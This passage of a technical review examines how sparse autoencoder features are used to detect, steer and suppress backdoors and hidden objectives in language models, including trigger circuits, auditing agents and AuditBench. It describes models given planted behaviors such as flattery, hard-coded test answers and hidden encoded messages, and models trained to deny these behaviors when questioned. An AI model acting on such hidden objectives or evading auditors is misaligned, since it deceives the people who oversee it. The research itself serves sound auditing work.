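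*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed choosing features by their effect on the output. The method starts with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to tokens directly to a feature's decoder direction, and takes the 20 tokens that the direction favors most.

The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with and without turning the feature up strongly. In each run they take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

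(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity. Computing it requires one extra run of the model per feature but no examples of the behavior, so an auditor who has no examples can still use it.

The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering moderately with it had no useful effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school". Steering with a feature for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

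Dropping features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of favored tokens in a short steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random did not significantly improve it. The researchers then ran their method on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers on whether they include a concept, read fluently and follow the instruction.

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
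|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, AxBench's published result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE steering, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE steering, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in steering, but they get that figure by comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published result. The gain over their own unfiltered run is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter, and those concepts may be the hardest to steer.

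The output score could mislead an auditor who used it to shorten a list of candidates. It suits features that promote particular tokens, such as one for the word "HATE". A feature for pleasing reward models might put chocolate in one answer and a needless decimal in another, so it has no fixed set of words to promote. Features from middle layers also tended to score low on both measures, and Marks and colleagues trained their dictionary on a middle layer. A lenient threshold, though, may not shorten the list at all. When *Look Before You Steer* applied a cutoff of 0.01 to 300 refusal candidates in Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 passed.

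A feature's effect on one prompt may also differ from its effect on others. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction. For instance, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt affects a different word each time. An auditor who tests a candidate on only one prompt could therefore see no effect, or the opposite of its effect elsewhere.

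### Side effects and random features

Steering can change a behavior by damaging the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal feature, which made a model more resistant to harmful requests but lowered its general performance. Performance also fell when they steered a feature related to philosophy, so the damage wasn't specific to safety. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts and how much it disturbs other features. Statistics that take little compute can partly predict both, but which ones are useful varies between models and dictionaries.

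Steering can damage a model, and an auditor can mistake the damage for evidence that a candidate feature causes the hidden behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature brought refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. If an auditor had steered with a suspicious candidate in that setup and seen the model stop refusing, this would have been little evidence that the candidate controls a hidden harmful mode, because nearly any feature might have had the same effect.

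Auditors often use another language model to judge whether thousands of answers show the behavior, and its errors can further confuse the results. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that ablating many features at once produced incoherent text that a safety judge flagged as harmful, and a human check supported this explanation. In a model with two billion parameters, one judge flagged most of the apparent jailbreaks, and a second judge didn't confirm them.

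Limiting incoherence helps when choosing how strongly to steer with a feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tries several strengths for each feature and keeps the one that induces the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers are incoherent. Random features have to go through the same procedure, because comparing a candidate at its best strength with a random feature at an arbitrary strength would favor the candidate. *Many Are My Names* also requires an effect to appear both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples, which takes little extra work and helps rule out lucky answers.

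Random features are a fair control only if they resemble the candidates. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so ablating a random one usually does nothing, and almost any active feature would look important by comparison. Hoang and colleagues therefore chose control features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones under test. They ablated groups of features in four tasks, using only examples the model normally answered correctly, and repeated each control with 20 random groups.

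| Task, with a TopK SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablating the selected group | Average accuracy after ablating a random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Applying labels defined in the prompt | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Applying an invented rule | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 73% | 98% |

The selected groups matter more than similarly active ones. But with a different SAE, the copying group lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points and random groups by 1.7, so ordinary disruption could explain a good part of the drop. For steering, the auditor should also add vectors of the same length for the candidate and the controls, since a longer vector does more damage in any direction.

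### Forty candidates and a hundred prompts

Suppose an auditor has 40 candidates and suspects that one of them makes a model write insecure code. Without steering, 5% of the model's answers contain a security flaw. The auditor increases each candidate's activation while the model answers 100 coding prompts, then counts the flawed answers. One candidate raises the rate to 20%, and the other 39 have no specific connection to insecure code.

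If those 39 have no effect, each has a 2.8% chance of producing ten or more flawed answers by luck. With ten as the passing mark, about one of them will pass. Trying four strengths and keeping the best could raise that to about four. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the auditor can apply the Bonferroni correction and require each result to have a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. That raises the passing mark to 14 flawed answers.

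But suppose any push of this size makes the model code worse and raises its rate of flaws to 12%. The correction assumed 5%, so it no longer protects the auditor from false positives.

| Flawed answers needed to pass | False positives if other candidates stay at 5% | False positives if any push gives 12% | Chance that the real cause passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 1.1 | 30 | 99.8% |
| 14 of 100 | 0.02 | 12 | 95% |
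| 24 of 100 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 19% |

With the stricter mark of 14, the auditor would find about 12 false causes along with the real one. Random-feature controls would reveal the problem because they would also average 12%. If the auditor then repeats the correction with 12% as the baseline, the mark rises to 24, and the real cause will probably not reach it.

The number of controls also limits the test. An irrelevant candidate has a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of beating all 20 random features, so about two out of 39 irrelevant candidates would do so.

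A second round can solve this with a moderate amount of extra work. The auditor keeps the 13 or so candidates that reached 14 flawed answers and tests each on 1,000 new prompts, along with a larger set of random features. The margin of error on each rate is then about two points, so a candidate at 20% stands out from the others at 12%. The prompts have to be new because the false positives passed the first round partly through luck on the old ones. In total, the candidates require 17,000 answers, and someone has to check every answer for security flaws.

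## Features that detect a backdoor and features that control it

In three studies from 2026, researchers intervened on SAE features in backdoored models whose triggers they knew. In the most detailed one, *LLM Forensics*, features that almost perfectly detected the trigger often had no measurable influence on what the model wrote.

### The trigger's path through the model

*LLM Forensics*, a September 2026 paper from the French computer science institute Inria, examined Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers had added the two language-switching backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, the French trigger works about 99% of the time. Two earlier studies of these models help explain where a feature could control the switch.

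*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length. It ranked the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, by how much each contributed to the triggered switch, and again by how much each contributed to continuing ordinary French or German text. In the 8B model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German, so the backdoor seems to reuse parts the model already had for choosing a language.

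*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last one. The residual stream at that token then carries the signal to the final layer, where the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) raises the scores of French words. Overwriting the activation at that token, at any layer, prevents the switch to French but also harms the model's other abilities. The trigger works at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, and 70% of the time when the order is fully reversed.

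Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French activations from English ones. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes labeled triggered prompts as English even though the model was about to write French, so an auditor looking for unexpected French features in those layers could easily miss the backdoor. The researchers suggest that the backdoor's signal is perpendicular to the direction separating French from English, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, which makes their explanation less certain than the probe result.

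### Perfect detectors with no control

To find features that detect the trigger, *LLM Forensics* used 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents, which contain about 100 million tokens. A feature counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and its F1 score measured how well its firing separated the triggered prompts from the rest. One leading feature fired on essentially every triggered prompt with a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms in all the control text. That much control text makes this a far more demanding test than Kumar's 2,000 trigger-free samples.

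The researchers then intervened on the features with the highest F1 scores, up to ten in total. They steered with each feature at four strengths on 100 English prompts and used a language-identification program to classify the continuations. They also ablated all of these features together, setting them to zero on prompts that contained the trigger, and measured how much less often the model responded in French or German. They passed the SAE's reconstruction to later layers without adding back the reconstruction error, and counted a result only if the model still switched languages at least half the time before any ablation.

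By their rule, a feature with a high F1 counts as a detector, but it counts as a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the switch or steering with it induces the target language without the trigger. They compared SAEs trained on three kinds of activation at layer 15: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

| Activation at layer 15 | Language | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
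|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MLP output | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention output | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

A feature can detect the trigger here without controlling the behavior because layers 3 to 7 have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream before layer 15. An SAE on layer 15's attention or MLP output captures only what that layer adds. Suppose the earlier layers contributed 10 units of the signal and layer 15's MLP adds 0.5 in response. A feature for that 0.5 could identify the trigger perfectly, but ablating it would leave 10 of the 10.5 units for later layers to use.

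Each table entry is the best result from four dictionaries, and entries in the same row can come from different dictionaries. The individual results for French in the residual stream vary widely.

| Features in the dictionary | Target for active features per token | F1 | French after reconstruction | French after ablation | Best steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
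| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 28% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | – | 1% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | – | 1% |

Only the first dictionary gives strong results on both interventions. The two with perfect F1 scores remove the switch to French as soon as their reconstruction replaces the activation, so ablation has nothing left to suppress. An auditor who chose a dictionary by F1 would therefore pick one of these two, which cannot be used for the ablation test.

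The successful ablation may also be less precise than it seems. An SAE with about one active feature per token represents each token's activation as a constant vector plus a multiple of one direction. If the trigger feature is the only active one, ablating it leaves only the constant, which is close to overwriting the whole activation. Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that overwriting this token's activation stops the switch. After ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, the expected language, but this doesn't measure whether the model lost other information from the prompt.

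### Suppressing the switch and inducing it

Results from other layers and from the smaller one-billion-parameter (1B) model show that a high F1 isn't necessary for control either. These are again the best results in each group.

| Model and layer | Language | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8 | French | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 1B, layer 12 | German | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
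| 8B, layer 26 | German | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 8B, layer 26, nested SAEs | French | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An auditor who kept only features with an F1 of at least 0.5, or only features that steer, would lose the German features in the second and third rows, which suppress most of the switching.

The researchers attribute the weak German steering to the models' training text, less than 1% of which is German. This explanation is incomplete, because the 8B model can evidently write German when steered along a suitable direction. In another of their experiments, a feature from an SAE trained without the trigger steered the model into German on 93% of prompts, at the same layer where the features in the earlier table never did.

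Some features that detect the trigger may fail to steer the model partly because of how the researchers set the steering strength. They multiplied each decoder direction by the feature's estimated highest activation on prompts without the trigger. A feature that fires only on the trigger has a highest activation of zero on such prompts, so the formula as written gives a steering vector of zero, whatever the decoder direction could do. The French dictionary that steered well also had a second candidate with a precision of 0.49, so it fired about as often on control text as on triggered prompts, and this may be the feature that induced French. The ablation results don't depend on this scaling, so they are better evidence that the attention and MLP features don't control the backdoor.

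The SAE's training text also affected how well its features controlled the backdoor. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the ordinary training mixture and 1% of an enriched one. At layer 15, enrichment raised the largest ablation drop from 0.02 to 0.92 for German and from 0.38 to 0.79 for French, although French steering fell from 0.95 to 0.89. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add triggered examples to the training text.

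Some detectors also respond to both triggers. In one layer-15 dictionary, the same feature had the highest F1 for French and for German. It could score 0.999 on each because the control text for one trigger did not include prompts with the other. Such a feature can flag a triggered prompt but can't show which language will follow. Among the layers where the comparison was possible, features with an F1 above 0.8 for both languages appeared in 13 of 27 in the 8B model and none of ten in the 1B model.

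### Gradient attribution at the last layer

Ablating and steering many features takes a lot of computing, so *LLM Forensics* also tried a cheaper estimate called gradient attribution. The researchers defined a score M as the total of the next-token scores for a set of French tokens minus that for a set of English tokens. The attribution of feature i is

activation of i × rate at which M changes as that activation changes

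The result estimates how much M would fall if the feature were ablated. The researchers called a candidate a "driver" if it was among the 20 features with the largest attributions, positive or negative, on at least half of 50 triggered prompts.

At layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, all three candidates were drivers. Two made the top 20 on 92% of prompts and the third on 68%. But steering with them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. The leading candidate fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but with a precision of only 19%, and its direction mostly promoted common French function words. The researchers conclude that these features reflect a language choice already made in earlier layers.

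A feature can contribute to a choice without deciding it. Suppose a model scores French words 10 points higher than English ones, and one feature supplies 2 of those points. The feature's attribution is 2, but ablating it still leaves French ahead by 8.

The criterion for labeling a feature a driver was also easy to meet. These SAEs were trained with a target of one active feature per token, and an inactive feature has an attribution of zero. If fewer than 20 features are active at the last token, every active feature with any effect on M is in the top 20. "Driver" then means little more than "active on at least half of the triggered prompts", which is true of any good detector by definition. Across all layers of the 8B model, 63 of 80 candidates met the criterion.

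### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

The experiment closest to a real audit used SAEs whose training text contained no triggers. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detector for French was in the attention output, with an F1 of 0.82, and the best for German was in the MLP output, with an F1 of 0.91. Steering with residual-stream features on ordinary English prompts switched the model's output to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time.

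Only the SAE's training was blind in this condition, which *LLM Forensics* describes as approximating a blind audit. The researchers still chose candidates by F1, calculated from triggered prompts and the activation at the trigger's last token. They also knew which languages to look for in the output. The experiment shows that a dictionary trained without the trigger can contain useful features, but not that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find them.

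As with insecure code, finding a feature that strongly steers the model toward French is weak evidence of a backdoor, because any model that can write French probably has features for it. Without the F1 ranking, an auditor could steer with every feature in the dictionary and find some that produce French, German or computer code, but these results would not identify the three Latin words that act as the trigger.

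Ablation could have tested whether the trigger uses the steering features, but replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the triggered rate to 16% for French and to zero for German before the researchers ablated anything. This may be because an SAE that never saw the trigger leaves the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error, where ablation can't remove it. But the missing trigger text can't be the only possible cause, because two of the dictionaries trained on enriched text also reduced the French rate to zero.

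At layer 26, the reconstruction preserved enough of the switch for the researchers to judge the effect of ablation. The largest drops were from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German, although the best French detector at that layer had an F1 of only 0.17. These dictionaries therefore contained features that contribute to the switch, but the researchers again needed the trigger to shortlist them.

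### Features shared by several backdoors

An auditor could instead plant backdoors in other copies of the model, find the features those backdoors share, and look for them in the suspect model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested much of this idea with publicly available SAEs in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026). They ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, and ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two.

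The researchers did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it answer only when given a password, and one made it print a fixed threatening sentence. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. The researchers then steered with these features in models with other backdoors, which they had not used to select the features. The table gives two percentages for each result. The first is how much the backdoor's success on triggered prompts fell when they turned the feature down, and the second is how often the behavior appeared on clean prompts when they turned it up.

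| Backdoor not used for selection | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44 / 11 | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 |
| Unsafe advice for a particular country | 79 / 13 | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 96 / 76 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 42 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 |

Suppression and induction also involve different features for unsafe advice. Feature 25828 suppresses the behavior but doesn't induce it, while feature 3459 induces it but does little to suppress it. An auditor without the trigger would see only the induction.

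But this may not reveal a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report steering the original model with the same features, so they can't rule out that it would give unsafe advice too. They also don't compare the features with random ones. For the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, all five features induced the target label on 65% to 91% of prompts. The task has only two labels, so a model that answered at random would give the target label half the time, and general disruption could explain part of the effect.

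Selecting features by comparing two models on triggered prompts has a similar weakness, because it finds features that fine-tuning changes on any prompt as well as features that respond to the backdoor. Subtracting the difference between the models on clean prompts would help separate the two groups of features.

The shared features were much weaker detectors than those in Gaperon. The researchers trained a classifier on features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a triggered prompt above a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Averaged over backdoors, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

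Removing the shared features' decoder directions while fine-tuning a model on poisoned data can also prevent a backdoor from forming. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and that of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate barely changed, falling from 32% to 29%. The method could protect a developer who fine-tunes on untrusted data, but it doesn't find a backdoor in a finished model.

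To check for damage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the directions removed. Llama and both Gemma models had slightly higher average scores with the directions removed. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with either method, which is what guessing would give, so their results can't show whether the models kept their abilities.

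### Restoring features to a clean model's values

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (August 2026) made the missing comparison by running clean and triggered inputs through both a clean model and a poisoned one. They then examined the features that contributed most to the change in the answer. Most of the tasks were text classification. The features fell into four groups, shown here with one example each.

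| Group | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The interaction feature is almost inactive until the poisoned model receives the trigger, so a search on clean inputs would miss it. The suppressed feature turns off when the backdoor activates, so a search of the most active features on a triggered prompt would miss it. Only the weight-modified feature would stand out to an auditor who had both models but not the trigger.

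Weight-modified features were the smallest group, at 8% of the leading features in attacks that changed the labels of poisoned training examples and 12% in attacks that left the labels correct and added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label. Interaction features were the largest group in the first kind of attack, and mixed features were the largest in the second. The exact shares are doubtful because raising the minimum activation in the sorting rule should make interaction features rarer, but in Llama their reported share in the first kind of attack rose from 38% to 96% when the minimum was raised from 0 to 1.

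To suppress the backdoors, Zeng and colleagues ranked the features differently, with a method that required neither the trigger nor the attacker's chosen answer. They compared each feature's average activation on suspicious inputs with its average on known clean inputs, and divided the difference by the feature's usual variation. They then reset the highest-ranked features to their values in a reference model and kept the reconstruction error.

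Before the intervention, many of the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the backdoors succeeded at most 28% of the time after the intervention, and usually less than 10%. Accuracy on clean inputs was at most 4.1 points lower than that of a model without a backdoor. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the highest success rate was about 15% and the largest loss of accuracy was 0.8 points.

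These are the best results the researchers found with little loss of accuracy, and a defender would need triggered inputs to find the same settings. The ranking also works only if the trigger is fairly common in the suspicious inputs, though nobody needs to have identified it. The interaction feature's average would rise by about 13.7 if every suspicious input contained the trigger, but by only 0.014 if one in a thousand did, and a rise that small could be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between the two sets.

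The better results also require a clean reference model that does the same job, and a defender who had one could simply use it instead. Because the method copies many feature values from the reference at once, its success shows that the selected features together account for much of the backdoor, but not that any particular feature does.

| Study | Use of triggered prompts in choosing features | Use of a clean model |
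|---|---|---|
| *LLM Forensics*, including the trigger-free SAEs | Known trigger, at its last token | None |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Known triggers of three other backdoors | Comparison with the original model |
| Zeng and colleagues, sorting features | Known trigger and target answer | Comparison with a clean fine-tuned model |
| Zeng and colleagues, suppressing backdoors | Suspicious inputs that include the unidentified trigger | Source of the replacement values |

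### From a language switch to a hidden objective

Kulumba and colleagues chose a language switch because it is harmless and easy to measure. They argue that any triggered behavior requires the model to recognize the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and change its output. The language switch seems reasonably comparable to a sleeper agent with a password, because the model can already write insecure code, just as it can already write French, and the trigger only has to select it. But Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of a model in the same way.

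The comparison is weaker when the condition is a broad association. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that linked 2027 with Israeli content and other years with a mixture of countries. The model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. For example, it named Mossad as the best intelligence agency. Their five shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably reduced this bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. An auditor might easily interpret these features but have little reason to suspect them.

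A planted objective like pleasing reward models differs even more from a language switch. It has no trigger phrase whose last token collects the signal, and it may be active in every conversation. An auditor may therefore have no prompts on which the condition is absent, which are needed to compute an F1 score. The output is also harder to check because the objective's effects vary by prompt, whereas steering a French feature produces French on any topic.

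The effects to measure are also smaller in the reward-model-pleasing model than in Gaperon. Gaperon seldom continues an English prompt in French without the trigger, so successful ablation can lower the rate of French continuations by 80 percentage points or more. In the reward-model-pleasing model, even an ablation that removed the special training's entire effect would lower the rate of rewarded biases by only 14 points, from 37% to 23%. With 100 independent responses in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the sample size that worked for the language switch would barely be enough to detect a 14-point drop. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,750 responses in each condition.

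## How often audits with these features succeed

The four teams in the blind auditing game could each audit the reward-model-pleasing model only once, because nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. Researchers can restart an AI agent on the same audit many times, with and without an SAE, and compare the results.

### Agents in the reward-model game

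In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an investigator agent, a language model that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop. This raised the success rate to 42%.

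Pooling could have helped more if the runs had been independent. With a 13% success rate per run, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ᵏ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. A rate of 42% from many runs suggests that the runs often failed for the same reasons, or that the outer loop didn't always select the right answer when a run had found it.

Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Both kinds of tools can lead an auditor to the planted documents, as when text search matched Team 1's SAE result, so they may partly duplicate each other.

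The researchers warn that the results may be unrepresentative because they also used this game to develop the agents. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help human auditors equally. An agent won by naming the hidden objective and didn't have to show that any feature caused the model's behavior.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

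Because a tool that works on one model may fail on another, *AuditBench* planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each behavior, which gave 56 models. Most of the behaviors are conditional, but none is triggered by a password.

| Behavior | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Always |
| Growing enthusiasm | As a conversation gets longer |
| Opposition to AI regulation | When the conversation turns to specific legislation |
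| Hard-coded answers to test cases | When a programming problem is impossible |
| Exploitable reward functions | When the user asks for a reward function |
| Encoded messages about AI welfare | When the model believes it is writing synthetic data |
| Only positive feedback | When the user is an Anthropic researcher |

The other seven include inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

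The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 transcripts that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which testers had observed the behavior in PRISM-4, a fictional model. During the audits, the system prompt identified every model as PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behavior.

Many of these models admitted the behavior when asked. According to the announcement of *AuditBench*, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. To suppress these confessions, the researchers used an automated attacker to collect them and a language model to rewrite the answers without the admissions. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the models on the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO),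 also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it suppressed confessions more effectively.

The first KTO models had an unintended flaw. They sometimes continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. Reading outputs was enough to find this. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behavior, which revealed the flaw, and a more targeted check then found it in 20% of the transcripts. They traced it to a bug in the training data, retrained the KTO models and repeated the experiments.

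The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten descriptions of possible hidden behaviors. Its instructions required each description to name the specific behavior and what activates it. A classifier counted the run as a success if any description matched the planted behavior. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

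Success here again means naming the behavior, and one correct description out of ten is enough for full credit. The agent's instructions also stated that the model had a planted behavior. All 56 models did have one, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behavior in a model without one.

### What the SAE tool gives the agent

The SAE tool lists the 50 most active features at each token of 50 fixed prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 filters the list before the agent sees it. The prompts ask about hidden aims, for example "What are you optimizing for that users don't know about?" The tool reads activations at layer 50 with an SAE that the company Goodfire made for the original Llama 3.3 70B, and the agent receives automatically generated labels for the features.

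The agent can't choose the prompts, and calling the tool again gives it no new text to search. It also can't ablate or steer a feature. If it sees something suspicious, it has to follow up by chatting with the model.

The 50 prompts have much in common. They all begin with the same system prompt, and the features on it are the same every time because a transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. Each prompt adds new information only from its question onward, and nearly all of the questions are about the model's secrets.

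The filters' instructions also rule out some features that would matter in other audits. The filter for low-level features excludes date fields, which could include the year that triggers a sleeper agent. The filter for coherence rejects features about AI systems and model identity, which could include the RM bias feature. Rejecting them makes sense when the prompts are about AI, because such features would be active in any model, but a planted objective may also involve AI.

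### Success rates

The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers measured what each additional tool contributed. Three of the tools draw out text that the model might not produce as an assistant. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue raw text without a chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 different inputs per call and returns all the results.

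| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool helped little on any of the four model types, and the logit lens did no better. Each type has 14 models and 224 runs per tool, so the margin of error on the difference between two tools could be as much as nine points. The SAE tool may therefore have helped slightly, but an improvement as large as that from scaffolded text completion would have been obvious.

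The 35.5% success rate for chat alone depends heavily on behaviors that appear in most conversations. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, and it identified the model that protects animals in 60 of 64 runs. If it found the first three in 90% of runs, its average on the other ten behaviors would be about 13%. That 13% is probably a better estimate than 35.5% for an auditor looking for a conditional behavior.

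The type of training also made a large difference. The table compares the average success rate of the five white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, with that of chat alone. The five are the SAE tool, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

| Behavior planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
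|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | SFT | within 1 point | about 31%, averaged with the row below |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower | about 31%, averaged with the row above |

The gain in the first row shouldn't be credited to SAEs. On those models, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat's 40%, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering toward confession were the strongest of the four, and would account for most of the gain if SAEs and the logit lens contributed little.

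Scaffolded text completion has a high overall success rate because of its results on the document-trained models. These models learned their behavior from documents describing it, so they could reproduce similar text when asked to continue a document. The reward-model-pleasing model reproduced text from its planted documents in the same way. On models trained only on demonstrations, the best tool overall was little better than chatting. For the transcript-trained KTO models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent perform worse.

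Training against confession also weakened the white-box tools, even though the models weren't trained to hide anything from an SAE. One possible reason is that the 50 prompts resemble the attacks used in that training. If a model has learned to avoid the secret when asked about it, features related to the secret may be less active on those prompts. The agent also has to confirm its suspicions by chatting with the model, which is harder when the model is better at evading questions.

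These results count more against this particular tool than against SAE features in general. Scaffolding raised the success rates of the black-box tools by roughly 17 to 23 points, and without it they were no better than chat. The SAE tool had no such help, because it always used the same prompts. A fairer comparison would let a helper model generate 100 varied conversations and return the features active on each. The dictionary was also made for the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added.

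Two differences may partly explain why interpretability was key in the reward-model game but SAEs helped little in *AuditBench*. The agents in the game could also search the training data, while the *AuditBench* agent had none to search. Features for the planted objective were active in almost every conversation in the game, while most of the behaviors in *AuditBench* depend on a narrower context.

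### A behavior that features exposed and one they missed

The SAE tool's clearest success was on a document-trained SFT model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's answers showed its bias.

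A gap this large would occur by luck in less than 1% of comparisons, but the researchers tested the SAE tool on 56 models and chose this case because the tool helped. The features' obvious connection to the behavior makes luck a less likely explanation. A more serious concern is that this model was one of 12 the researchers used to develop their tools and choose the coherence threshold of 0.4.

Audits could also find this behavior without the features. They succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, and 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion.

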